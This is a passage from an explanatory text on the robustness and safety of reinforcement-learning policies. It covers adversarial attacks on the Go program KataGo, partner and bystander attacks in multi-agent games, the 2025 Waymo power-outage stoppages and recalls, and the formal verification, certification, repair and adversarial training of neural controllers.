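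| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beats KataGo but otherwise plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. Self-play can miss this kind of rock-paper-scissors pattern.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of a game that it is about to lose, and often drops only one move before the capture. The estimate therefore gives no useful warning of the loss, just as a large action margin was poor evidence that a network had learned the right action.

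Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. The trained adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never played either before. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

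A flaw must cover a broad class of positions, rather than only those reached by one exact sequence of moves, if a person can exploit it from memory in many games and against different programs. In the pixel attacks, by contrast, the policy was right on the original image and wrong on one very close to it.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and diverged in a few channels of the 26th. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. This narrows down where the network handles rings, but it does not explain why KataGo misjudges them.

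### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

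Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more thorough defence would hold. They examined three:

- *Training on attack positions.* They tested KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of this training as the one that Wang and colleagues had beaten.
- *Repeated attack and defence.* Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the result. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
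- *A different kind of network.* KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

New adversaries beat all of them at some search budgets:

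| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
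| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. A dead group of the adversary's stones then becomes alive. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under this rule and receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

All the other attacks in the table involve a ring. People see little difference between the variants and find none of them hard to defend against. KataGo learned to beat the attacks it had trained on, but not to recognise the general danger. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, which gives some hope that training on a large enough collection of attacks would work. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, since training the adversaries in the nine rounds took 18 times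 as much computing as training the defender.

The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause. Even the original adversary, which trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which all these programs have in common. That fits the argument about shared misjudgements, but they did not train a strong program without self-play for comparison, and they allow that deep learning in general could be responsible. They also mention a program from other researchers that combines both kinds of network. It judges a set of cyclic positions more reliably than a convolutional network of similar size, but still makes mistakes.

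### Does more search remove the flaw?

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the gains are slow. The two highest search budgets were tested with only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. KataGo's apparent improvement over 1 million visits may therefore be due to chance. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

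The way search works explains much of this. It tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of these positions, thousands of evaluations only repeat the same mistake. Search corrects it when a sequence runs far enough to reach the capture, or at least a position that the network evaluates correctly. If the program considered just two moves at every turn, looking one move further ahead would double the work, so going from 4,096 to 10 million visits would extend the search by only about 11 moves. KataGo's search is more selective than this, but it selects moves partly using the same mistaken evaluations.

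Search seems to help more if the network has had some training against the attack. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, the adversary from the last round still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. Combining training and search can make an attack much harder, but so far it has not removed the flaw. Drivers and robots also have far less time than Go players to think about each action.

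### Partners with different conventions

Unlike Go players, drivers and pedestrians mostly share the goal of avoiding collisions. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on the left or on the right, and either works if both choose the same side. The vehicle in the obstacle example could choose a side on its own, but here the right action depends on what the other agent does. A policy that is perfect with one partner can therefore fail with another who is equally competent.

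Lauffer and colleagues found such a failure in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes for a shared reward. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. It had learned to assume that cooks move around each other clockwise. When its partner went anticlockwise, the two got in each other's way and scored 4.6.

An ordinary adversary would not have revealed this. Its goal is to minimise the victim's reward, and in a shared kitchen the easiest way is to stop working or stand in front of the plates. No partner could do well against that, so the result contains no information about the victim's weaknesses. A simple version of the game, with a reward for each combination of choices, makes the problem clear:

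| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise | Partner blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim goes clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always blocks. Lauffer and colleagues add the condition that the adversary must be *rational*, which means that its policy must be the best possible response to at least one policy that a partner could have. In symbols, the adversary $\pi_A$ solves

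$$\min_{\pi_A} U(\pi_V,\pi_A) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_A \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi',$$

where $U$ is the shared reward, $\pi_V$ the victim and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ the set of best responses to a partner $\pi'$. Blocking is never a best response, so the condition excludes it. Going anticlockwise is the best response to an anticlockwise partner, so the adversary may do that to a clockwise victim. The victim can learn something useful from this failure. Even if it could not see its partner, it could choose each direction half the time and earn an average of 0.5 with either kind of partner.

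Checking the condition for every possible partner would be impractical, so the method, Rational Policy Gradient, gives the adversary a training partner called a *manipulator*. The adversary tries only to score well with the manipulator, which keeps the adversary rational. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that the habits the adversary learns from it lead to a low score with the victim. For instance, an anticlockwise manipulator produces an anticlockwise adversary. To choose its adjustments, the manipulator calculates how a change in its behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

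This leaves a loophole, because the manipulator could win by making the adversary too unfamiliar with the victim to play well. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a small amount of training in which the adversary and the victim play together for the shared reward.

They also compared attacks in a coin-collecting game in which the agents cannot see each other. Against an ordinary adversary, every victim scored zero, however well it had trained. One of the rational attacks reduced the score of an agent trained by self-play from 0.98 to 0.16, but reduced that of an agent trained with one of the new methods only from 0.93 to 0.84. A different rational attack hardly affected the self-play agent, so passing one such test does not show that an agent can work with every partner.

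In these games it is hard to say which agent made the mistake. Cooks that move clockwise and cooks that move anticlockwise are both competent, but a decision boundary that suits one partner is wrong for the other. Better training with a single partner cannot solve this. The agent has to recognise its partner's habits and adapt, as agents trained with one of Lauffer and colleagues' methods did in several kitchens.

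### Bystanders

An agent can also cause a failure without being an opponent or a partner. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no part in the victims' task. The bystanders have no access to the victims' reward and are instead rewarded for observable signs of failure, such as damage to the victims or delays in the victims' task. When the bystanders observe only part of the scene, a network estimates this reward.

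Peng and colleagues report that bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 80 per cent on a motorway and 40 per cent at an intersection. More bystanders and harder tasks made the attack more effective.

These figures may combine two effects, which win rates alone cannot separate. A neutral car can mislead a driving policy by its movements, but it can also get in the way, which a reward for causing delay encourages. A test like the hidden blocker would help, because a policy that fails even when it cannot observe the other agent was probably physically blocked. The result would be harder to interpret on a road, since hiding a car that is in the way could itself cause a crash.

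### A driverless fleet in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

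Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo reported 1,593 *stoppages* to the state regulator, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One car can stop several times, so the number of separate cars may have been lower.

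Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came so close together that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can proceed more decisively.

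A backlog like this can develop quickly. Suppose a fleet normally sends 100 requests an hour and its staff can answer 300. If an outage raises the number to 1,000, the queue grows by 700 an hour, and a car that asks for help an hour into the outage waits about two hours and twenty minutes. Asking for help is sensible in an unfamiliar situation, but a system designed for a few separate requests can fail when hundreds of cars meet the same situation at once.

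Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked others, and that treating each vehicle as independent could make such a jam hard to clear. Emergency services also had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, with one caller on hold for 53 minutes.

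Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Outsiders cannot fully check this explanation, because Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has. None of these accounts traces the stoppages to a neural network error, let alone to a misplaced decision boundary.

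Later incidents involved driving decisions more directly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a lower figure of 3,871 vehicles. Days before the recalls, California had barred the cars from its freeways, partly because three had driven into construction zones and one had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. An earlier recall had followed similar incidents at closed ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

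A police officer who signals traffic to stop at a green light changes the correct action for a self-driving car. If the car drives on, it may have failed to detect the officer, misclassified the gesture, or classified it correctly but given it too little weight. To tell these apart, engineers would have to replay the recordings and change one part at a time, as Gleave and colleagues did when they hid the blocker.

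## Proving a policy safe and repairing it

Formal verification can check how a policy acts in every situation in a given set, including rare ones, whereas a recording of an incident shows how it acted in only one. Engineers do this by reasoning mathematically about the network's formula, so they need its weights. To verify a closed loop, they also need a model of the environment.

### The question and why it is hard

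A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs, and checks whether any input in the set leads to a forbidden output. It may return such an input as a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

The ACAS Xu networks were the first well-known test case. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. If every ReLU could be on or off independently, there would be $2^{300}$ activation patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

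For any one pattern the network is linear, and linear programming can answer the question quickly. The difficulty is the number of patterns. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when necessary. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) recall in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

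Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that no known algorithm always solves quickly. The task in 3-SAT is to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is true.

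A small ReLU network can represent any such puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.5)$ is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

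NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Kaulen and colleagues' competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable. These networks are mainly there to expose faulty verifiers, since the organisers know the right answers in advance.

### Bounds and splitting

Most current verifiers start by calculating bounds on the output. Suppose engineers want to prove that the car with the three-unit network does not brake at any gap from 35 to 45 metres. They have to show that

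$$m(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6)$$

is never positive for $x$ between 3.5 and 4.5. The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates the range of each unit separately and then adds up the extremes:

| Range of $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6)$ | Bounds on $m(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
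| 3.5 to 4 | 3.5 to 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 4 to 4.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 to 0 |

The first row is inconclusive because its upper bound is positive. That bound combines the first unit's value at 35 metres with the second unit's value at 45 metres, but the gap cannot be both at once. Splitting the range at 40 metres reduces this error and gives upper bounds of −0.5 and 0. The car brakes only if $m$ is positive, so these bounds complete the proof. A bound of exactly 0 leaves no margin for rounding error, but another split at 42.5 metres would lower it to −0.25.

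In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain a more accurate method. The verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each unit between two straight lines, so the bounds still depend on $x$. Between 3.5 and 4.5, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ never rises above the line $0.5(x-3.5)$, which joins its two end points. The first unit equals $x$ and the third is off, so

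$$m(x) \le 3 - x + 2 \cdot 0.5\,(x - 3.5) = -0.5.$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. In this case −0.5 is even the true maximum.

The program first searches quickly for a counterexample. If the engineers had asked about gaps from 35 to 55 metres, it would probably have found one, such as 52 metres, where $m$ is 0.2 and the car brakes falsely. If it finds none, the program calculates bounds for the whole set, and splits the set only if the bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

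Splitting the input ranges works best when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 boxes, but doing the same for 3,072 image inputs would produce $2^{3072}$. For large networks, verifiers can instead split individual units into on and off cases.

### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP 2025 compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems. ACAS Xu is now one of the standard sets, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN came first overall and solved 2,575 checks in the competition's main track. The problems differ greatly in size:

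| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs that each check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom, indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Images from camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A range of aircraft encounters |
| cersyve, safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped regions around the target state |

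These are the sizes of the problems, and the tools did not necessarily solve every check in time. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of its checks allowed changes to only one pixel. In general, the larger the network, the smaller the set of inputs a verifier can handle. A proof of closed-loop safety usually has to cover a large part of the state space, which limits it to small networks. Vision-language-action models typically have billions of parameters and act on camera images, so they are well beyond the scale of the control problems in the table.

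Verifiers also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to a millionth, the number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, which placed second in the competition, and from 2 to 20 for CORA, which placed fourth. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule. In the long term, the competition's organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

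### From one decision to the closed loop

Bak and Tran pointed out that aircraft using ACAS Xu can collide even if every network has the required properties. To rule out collisions, a verifier has to follow the closed loop over many steps. It computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state the loop can enter from the permitted starting states.

The calculation usually starts with a box of states. The verifier bounds the actions the policy can take in the box, uses the dynamics model to bound the next states, and encloses these in a new box. It repeats this for each step and also bounds the motion between decisions. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the loop is safe for that number of steps.

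The boxes contain every state the loop can reach, but usually many others too, and this error can accumulate. Suppose a car is at most 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and its policy halves the offset $x$ at each step by moving the car sideways by $u = -0.5x$. If the verifier bounds $x$ and $u$ separately, $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new offset $x + u$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies the width of the box by 1.5. After ten steps the box extends 58 metres to each side, although the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

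Linear bounds avoid this error because they preserve the relation between $u$ and $x$. Some error remains when the verifier encloses a tilted or curved set of states in an axis-aligned box. Using smaller boxes reduces it, but the verifier must then track more of them. If an enclosure touches the unsafe set, the policy may be unsafe, or the enclosure may be too large.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition includes a category for verifying control loops that contain neural networks. In one task, Docking2D, a spacecraft has to approach a docking point without going too fast. Kresse and colleagues report that no entry in 2025 could certify the competition's policy for the full set of starting states, even though the specification covers only 40 steps.

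### Guarantees without a time limit

A *certificate* is a function of the state that changes in a predictable direction. Checking how it changes over one step, or at one instant, is therefore enough to cover all future time, without following the loop step by step.

A *barrier certificate* $h$ is negative in every unsafe state. If the loop starts where $h$ is zero or positive, and $h$ can never fall below zero, then the loop never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, this follows if

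$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h \quad \text{wherever } h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The function may fall while it is large, but has to slow down as it approaches zero.

For the car, a suitable function is the distance left before it must brake:

$$h(d,v) = d - 5 - \frac{v^2}{16}.$$

It is negative exactly in the losing set. When the car continues at speed $v$, $h$ falls by $v$ metres per second. With $\alpha = 2$, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may therefore continue as long as $h$ is at least 10, which means down to a distance of 40 metres. When it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the distance $d$ still falls at rate $v$, but the stopping distance $v^2/16$ falls equally fast:

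$$\dot h = -v + \frac{2v}{16}\cdot 8 = 0.$$

If the car starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle and keeps braking, $h$ stays at 10 until the car stops 15 metres away. For a neural policy, the verifier has to check the inequality in every state where $h$ is not negative, but it doesn't have to simulate the journey.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ provides a guarantee that the loop also reaches its target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and shrinks by at least a fraction $\kappa$ at every step:

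$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t).$$

For the car in its lane, $V = x^2$ works, because halving $x$ reduces $V$ by 75 per cent. The verifier usually checks the condition for every state that is in a box around the target and has $V$ below some limit. It also has to check that the next state is still in the box, because the proof doesn't cover states outside it.

Engineers can write certificates by hand for simple systems, but for complex ones researchers train a second network to act as the certificate. One method is to search for states that violate the condition, add them to the training data and repeat. Another is to train directly on the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone, the second method produced a model five times faster to verify. A policy may still be safe even if neither method finds a certificate.

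### Repairing a policy that fails

Engineers cannot certify a policy if its safety proof fails. Retraining may remove the problem but create new ones elsewhere. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, changes the policy only where the proof requires it.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues used Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which learn by gradient descent like ordinary networks but run as digital circuits made of lookup tables. The action within a cell is known exactly, so the verifier doesn't have to bound the network. It proceeds as follows:

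1. Start with boxes that contain all the permitted starting states, and calculate boxes for the states that the loop can reach next. Cut these along the borders of the cells, so that each has a single action.
2. Continue until the action in some box could lead into the unsafe set or a known part of the losing set.
3. Try other actions in that box. If none is safe, go back one step and look for an action after which every resulting box still has a safe action. Go back further if necessary.
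4. Add boxes from which there is provably no escape to the known part of the losing set.
5. Choose one action for each cell so that all the repairs work together and the policy stays close to the original. If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, go back further to find alternatives.
6. Change the policy and resume the calculation from the first step that the changes affect.

Suppose the car's policy never brakes at 20 metres per second. The calculation would first fail when the car is about to cross the 5-metre limit. Braking there is far too late, so the search would have to go back about a dozen steps, to 31 metres, to find a repair.

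ReachECO finishes when it has covered the required number of steps, or earlier if all the boxes for the next step lie inside those for the current one. In that case the loop can never reach anything new, so the guarantee has no time limit. If the search gets back to the starting states without finding a repair, ReachECO returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any policy it certifies is safe in the modelled system. If the search is exhaustive, it also finds a repair whenever one exists that the boxes are accurate enough to certify.

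They tested ReachECO on three tasks, and it certified every controller:

| Task | Controllers | Changes to the policy | Time per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a slower car | 5 | About 13% of the policy | 19 seconds on average |
| Docking a spacecraft (Docking2D) | 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering past two obstacles (Car2D) | 1 | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

The car-following proofs have no time limit and cover about 96 per cent of the relevant states from which a crash is avoidable. In a smaller version of the task, learning the losing set during the search cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. In the full version, trying 11 actions at every step was impractical because the search had to extend at least 11 steps ahead. The search became feasible when full braking was the only alternative action.

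In the docking task, the calculation ran for more than 850 steps until every box had reached the goal. The 3,309 changed cells were less than 0.001 per cent of the total, so this policy has over 330 million cells. This result is much stronger than those of the 2025 competition, but competition entries had to verify a given network with smooth tanh units, whereas Kresse and colleagues trained controllers that are easier to verify and were free to change them.

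The Car2D controller had passed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. The simulated runs had rarely visited some of the cells that ReachECO then changed. These cells may have contained real errors in rare states, like the unsafe regions that Corsi and colleagues measured, or they may have been harmless and looked unsafe because the boxes were too large. Kresse and colleagues don't determine which, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

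This method does not apply directly to the three-unit network, because the network's action is not constant within the cells of a fixed grid. An ordinary network with a few inputs can be converted into such a grid, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

### Updating a policy without losing the proof

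A certified policy may need retraining for a new task, and any change to its weights invalidates the proof. SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, proves safety in advance for a range of weights. It first lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. It then uses interval propagation to find how far each weight can change while every resulting policy still chooses a safe action in all the listed states.

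As a small example, suppose a policy brakes when $b - wx$ is positive, with $b = 3$ and $w = 1$, and has to brake at a gap of 20 metres, where $x = 2$. If both weights may change by up to $\beta$, the lowest possible value there is

$$(3 - \beta) - 2(1 + \beta) = 1 - 3\beta.$$

This is positive as long as $\beta$ is less than a third. SafeAdapt can then train the policy on the new task with any gradient-based method. After each update, it resets any weight outside its permitted range to the nearest limit.

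Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one Frozen Lake map and then retrained them on another with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Afterwards, they tested the agents on the old map again:

| Method | Listed states with a safe action | Episodes without an unsafe action |
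|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

With all three methods, agents learned to reach the goal on the new map every time. In a second game, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, only 93 per cent of the listed states were safe after ordinary retraining, yet every test episode was safe. The remaining errors were in states the agents did not visit, so running test episodes alone would not have revealed them.

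The guarantee covers only the old task. An agent can still fall into holes on the new map while it learns, and it may forget how to do the old task well. In the apple game, SafeAdapt's average reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The method also needs a finite list of states, and its definition of an unsafe action looks only one step ahead, which isn't far enough for a car. Anisimov and colleagues suggest labelling actions with a safety filter that looks several steps ahead.

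### When a proof stops applying

A proof covers rare and common states equally, so it does not depend on how often the policy visits them. This is a major advantage over the statistical bounds from testing. Other kinds of distribution shift can still void a proof. For the five places where Wibowo and colleagues locate a change, the effects are:

| What changes | Does the proof still apply? |
|---|---|
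| Starting states | Yes, if they are in the set that the proof covers |
| Observations | Only if the model of the sensors allows for the change |
| Dynamics, including other agents | Only if the model of the dynamics allows for the change |
| Reward | Yes, but the old definition of "unsafe" may no longer be the right one |
| Execution of the policy | Only if the proof allows for the new rounding errors |

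The barrier certificate was calculated correctly for a dry road. It fails on the wet road, where braking is half as strong, because its value falls at a rate of $v/2$ even during full braking.

Kresse and colleagues' car-following proofs assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 5 metres apart. If both keep that speed, they never collide. But if the front car brakes hard and the rear car starts braking equally hard half a second later, the rear car needs 10 metres more to stop, so it hits the front car.

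Cameras are particularly difficult to model. One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2025 concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. To make it verifiable, researchers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A proof about the combined network applies only to images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record something quite different.

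Engineers can make a proof more robust by including a range of disturbances. The verifier treats the disturbance $w$ as an additional input, which makes the check harder. Li and colleagues give a condition for this case, which allows each disturbance to add up to $\nu$ to the Lyapunov function:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) + \nu.$$

If $V$ starts at or below a limit $\rho$ and $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, it never exceeds $\rho$, because when $V = \rho$ each step removes at least as much as the disturbance can add. As before, the loop must also stay within the verified box. For the car that halves its offset, $V = |x|$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. If wind gusts can move the car sideways by at most 0.2 metres per step, a car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre stays within that distance. With gusts of up to 0.3 metres, it is only certain to stay within 0.6 metres.

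Covering more disturbances usually makes the policy more cautious. If the brakes may slow the car by anything from 4 to 8 metres per second every second, a certificate for the whole range has to hold for the weakest braking, so a certified policy would have to keep to the wet-road braking distance even on a dry road. Engineers can measure a plausible range for brakes and wind, but limits on what a camera might record or what another driver might do are much harder to set.

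## Training for robustness and monitoring in use

Engineers cannot prove a policy safe when they cannot specify what a camera might record or what another driver might do. They can still train the policy to withstand disturbances, and they can add a separate monitor that checks it during use and intervenes. Robust training often makes a policy worse at its ordinary task, and a monitor has to detect a few dangerous moments among a very large number of safe ones.

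### Training against the worst observation

Adversarial training exposes a policy to the perturbations that mislead it most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave it a formal basis, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In each true state $s$, an adversary shows the policy a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. This set might contain every observation in which no number differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$. The policy acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its own worst adversary:

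$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Such problems differ from ordinary ones in that acting at random can be the best response to an attack, and in some of them no single policy is best from every starting state. In an example with three states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right action always earns 1 point, so the best policy without an adversary has a value of 100. An adversary that may show any state in place of any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that chooses by coin toss in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary.

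Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack can cost a policy at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step and $D$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities can change within $B(s)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy cannot lose more than 100 in any case, so the bound is uninformative once $D$ exceeds half a percentage point. Its practical use is to suggest a training goal, because if the action never changes within $B(s)$, the attack costs nothing.

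For a DQN policy, Zhang and colleagues turn this goal into a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the network's preferred action in the true state. The term is smallest when $a^*$ scores at least $c$ higher than every other action throughout $B(s)$, so training pushes the decision boundary away from the visited states. The algorithm finds the worst $\hat s$ either by following the gradient or by calculating linear bounds like those in formal verification, but only the bounds yield a certificate.

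The regulariser treats the network's current choice as correct. With $c = 0.1$ and readings that may be off by 5 metres, it would therefore not correct the three-unit network's false braking at 60 metres.

### What the certificate covers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games with perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel. Each cell gives the average score without an attack and then with one:

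| Game | Ordinary DQN | DQN trained on attacked frames | DQN with regulariser | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 30 → 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |

An action counts as certified if no perturbation within the limit can change it. In Pong, every action in the test runs was certified, so the scores of those runs are also guaranteed. In BankHeist, a single uncertified action could take the game into states that the test runs never reached, where the certificates do not apply. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, only 47.5 per cent of actions were certified, although the attack did not lower the score. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible to certify the reward in most tasks.

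Simply adding attacked frames to the training data did not help. For a simulated humanoid, attacking half of the training steps reduced the reward from 5,271 to 234, measured without an attack. With a version of the regulariser for continuous actions, the reward was 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the most damaging attack tested. The same attack cut the ordinary policy's reward to 884.

### An adversary that plans ahead

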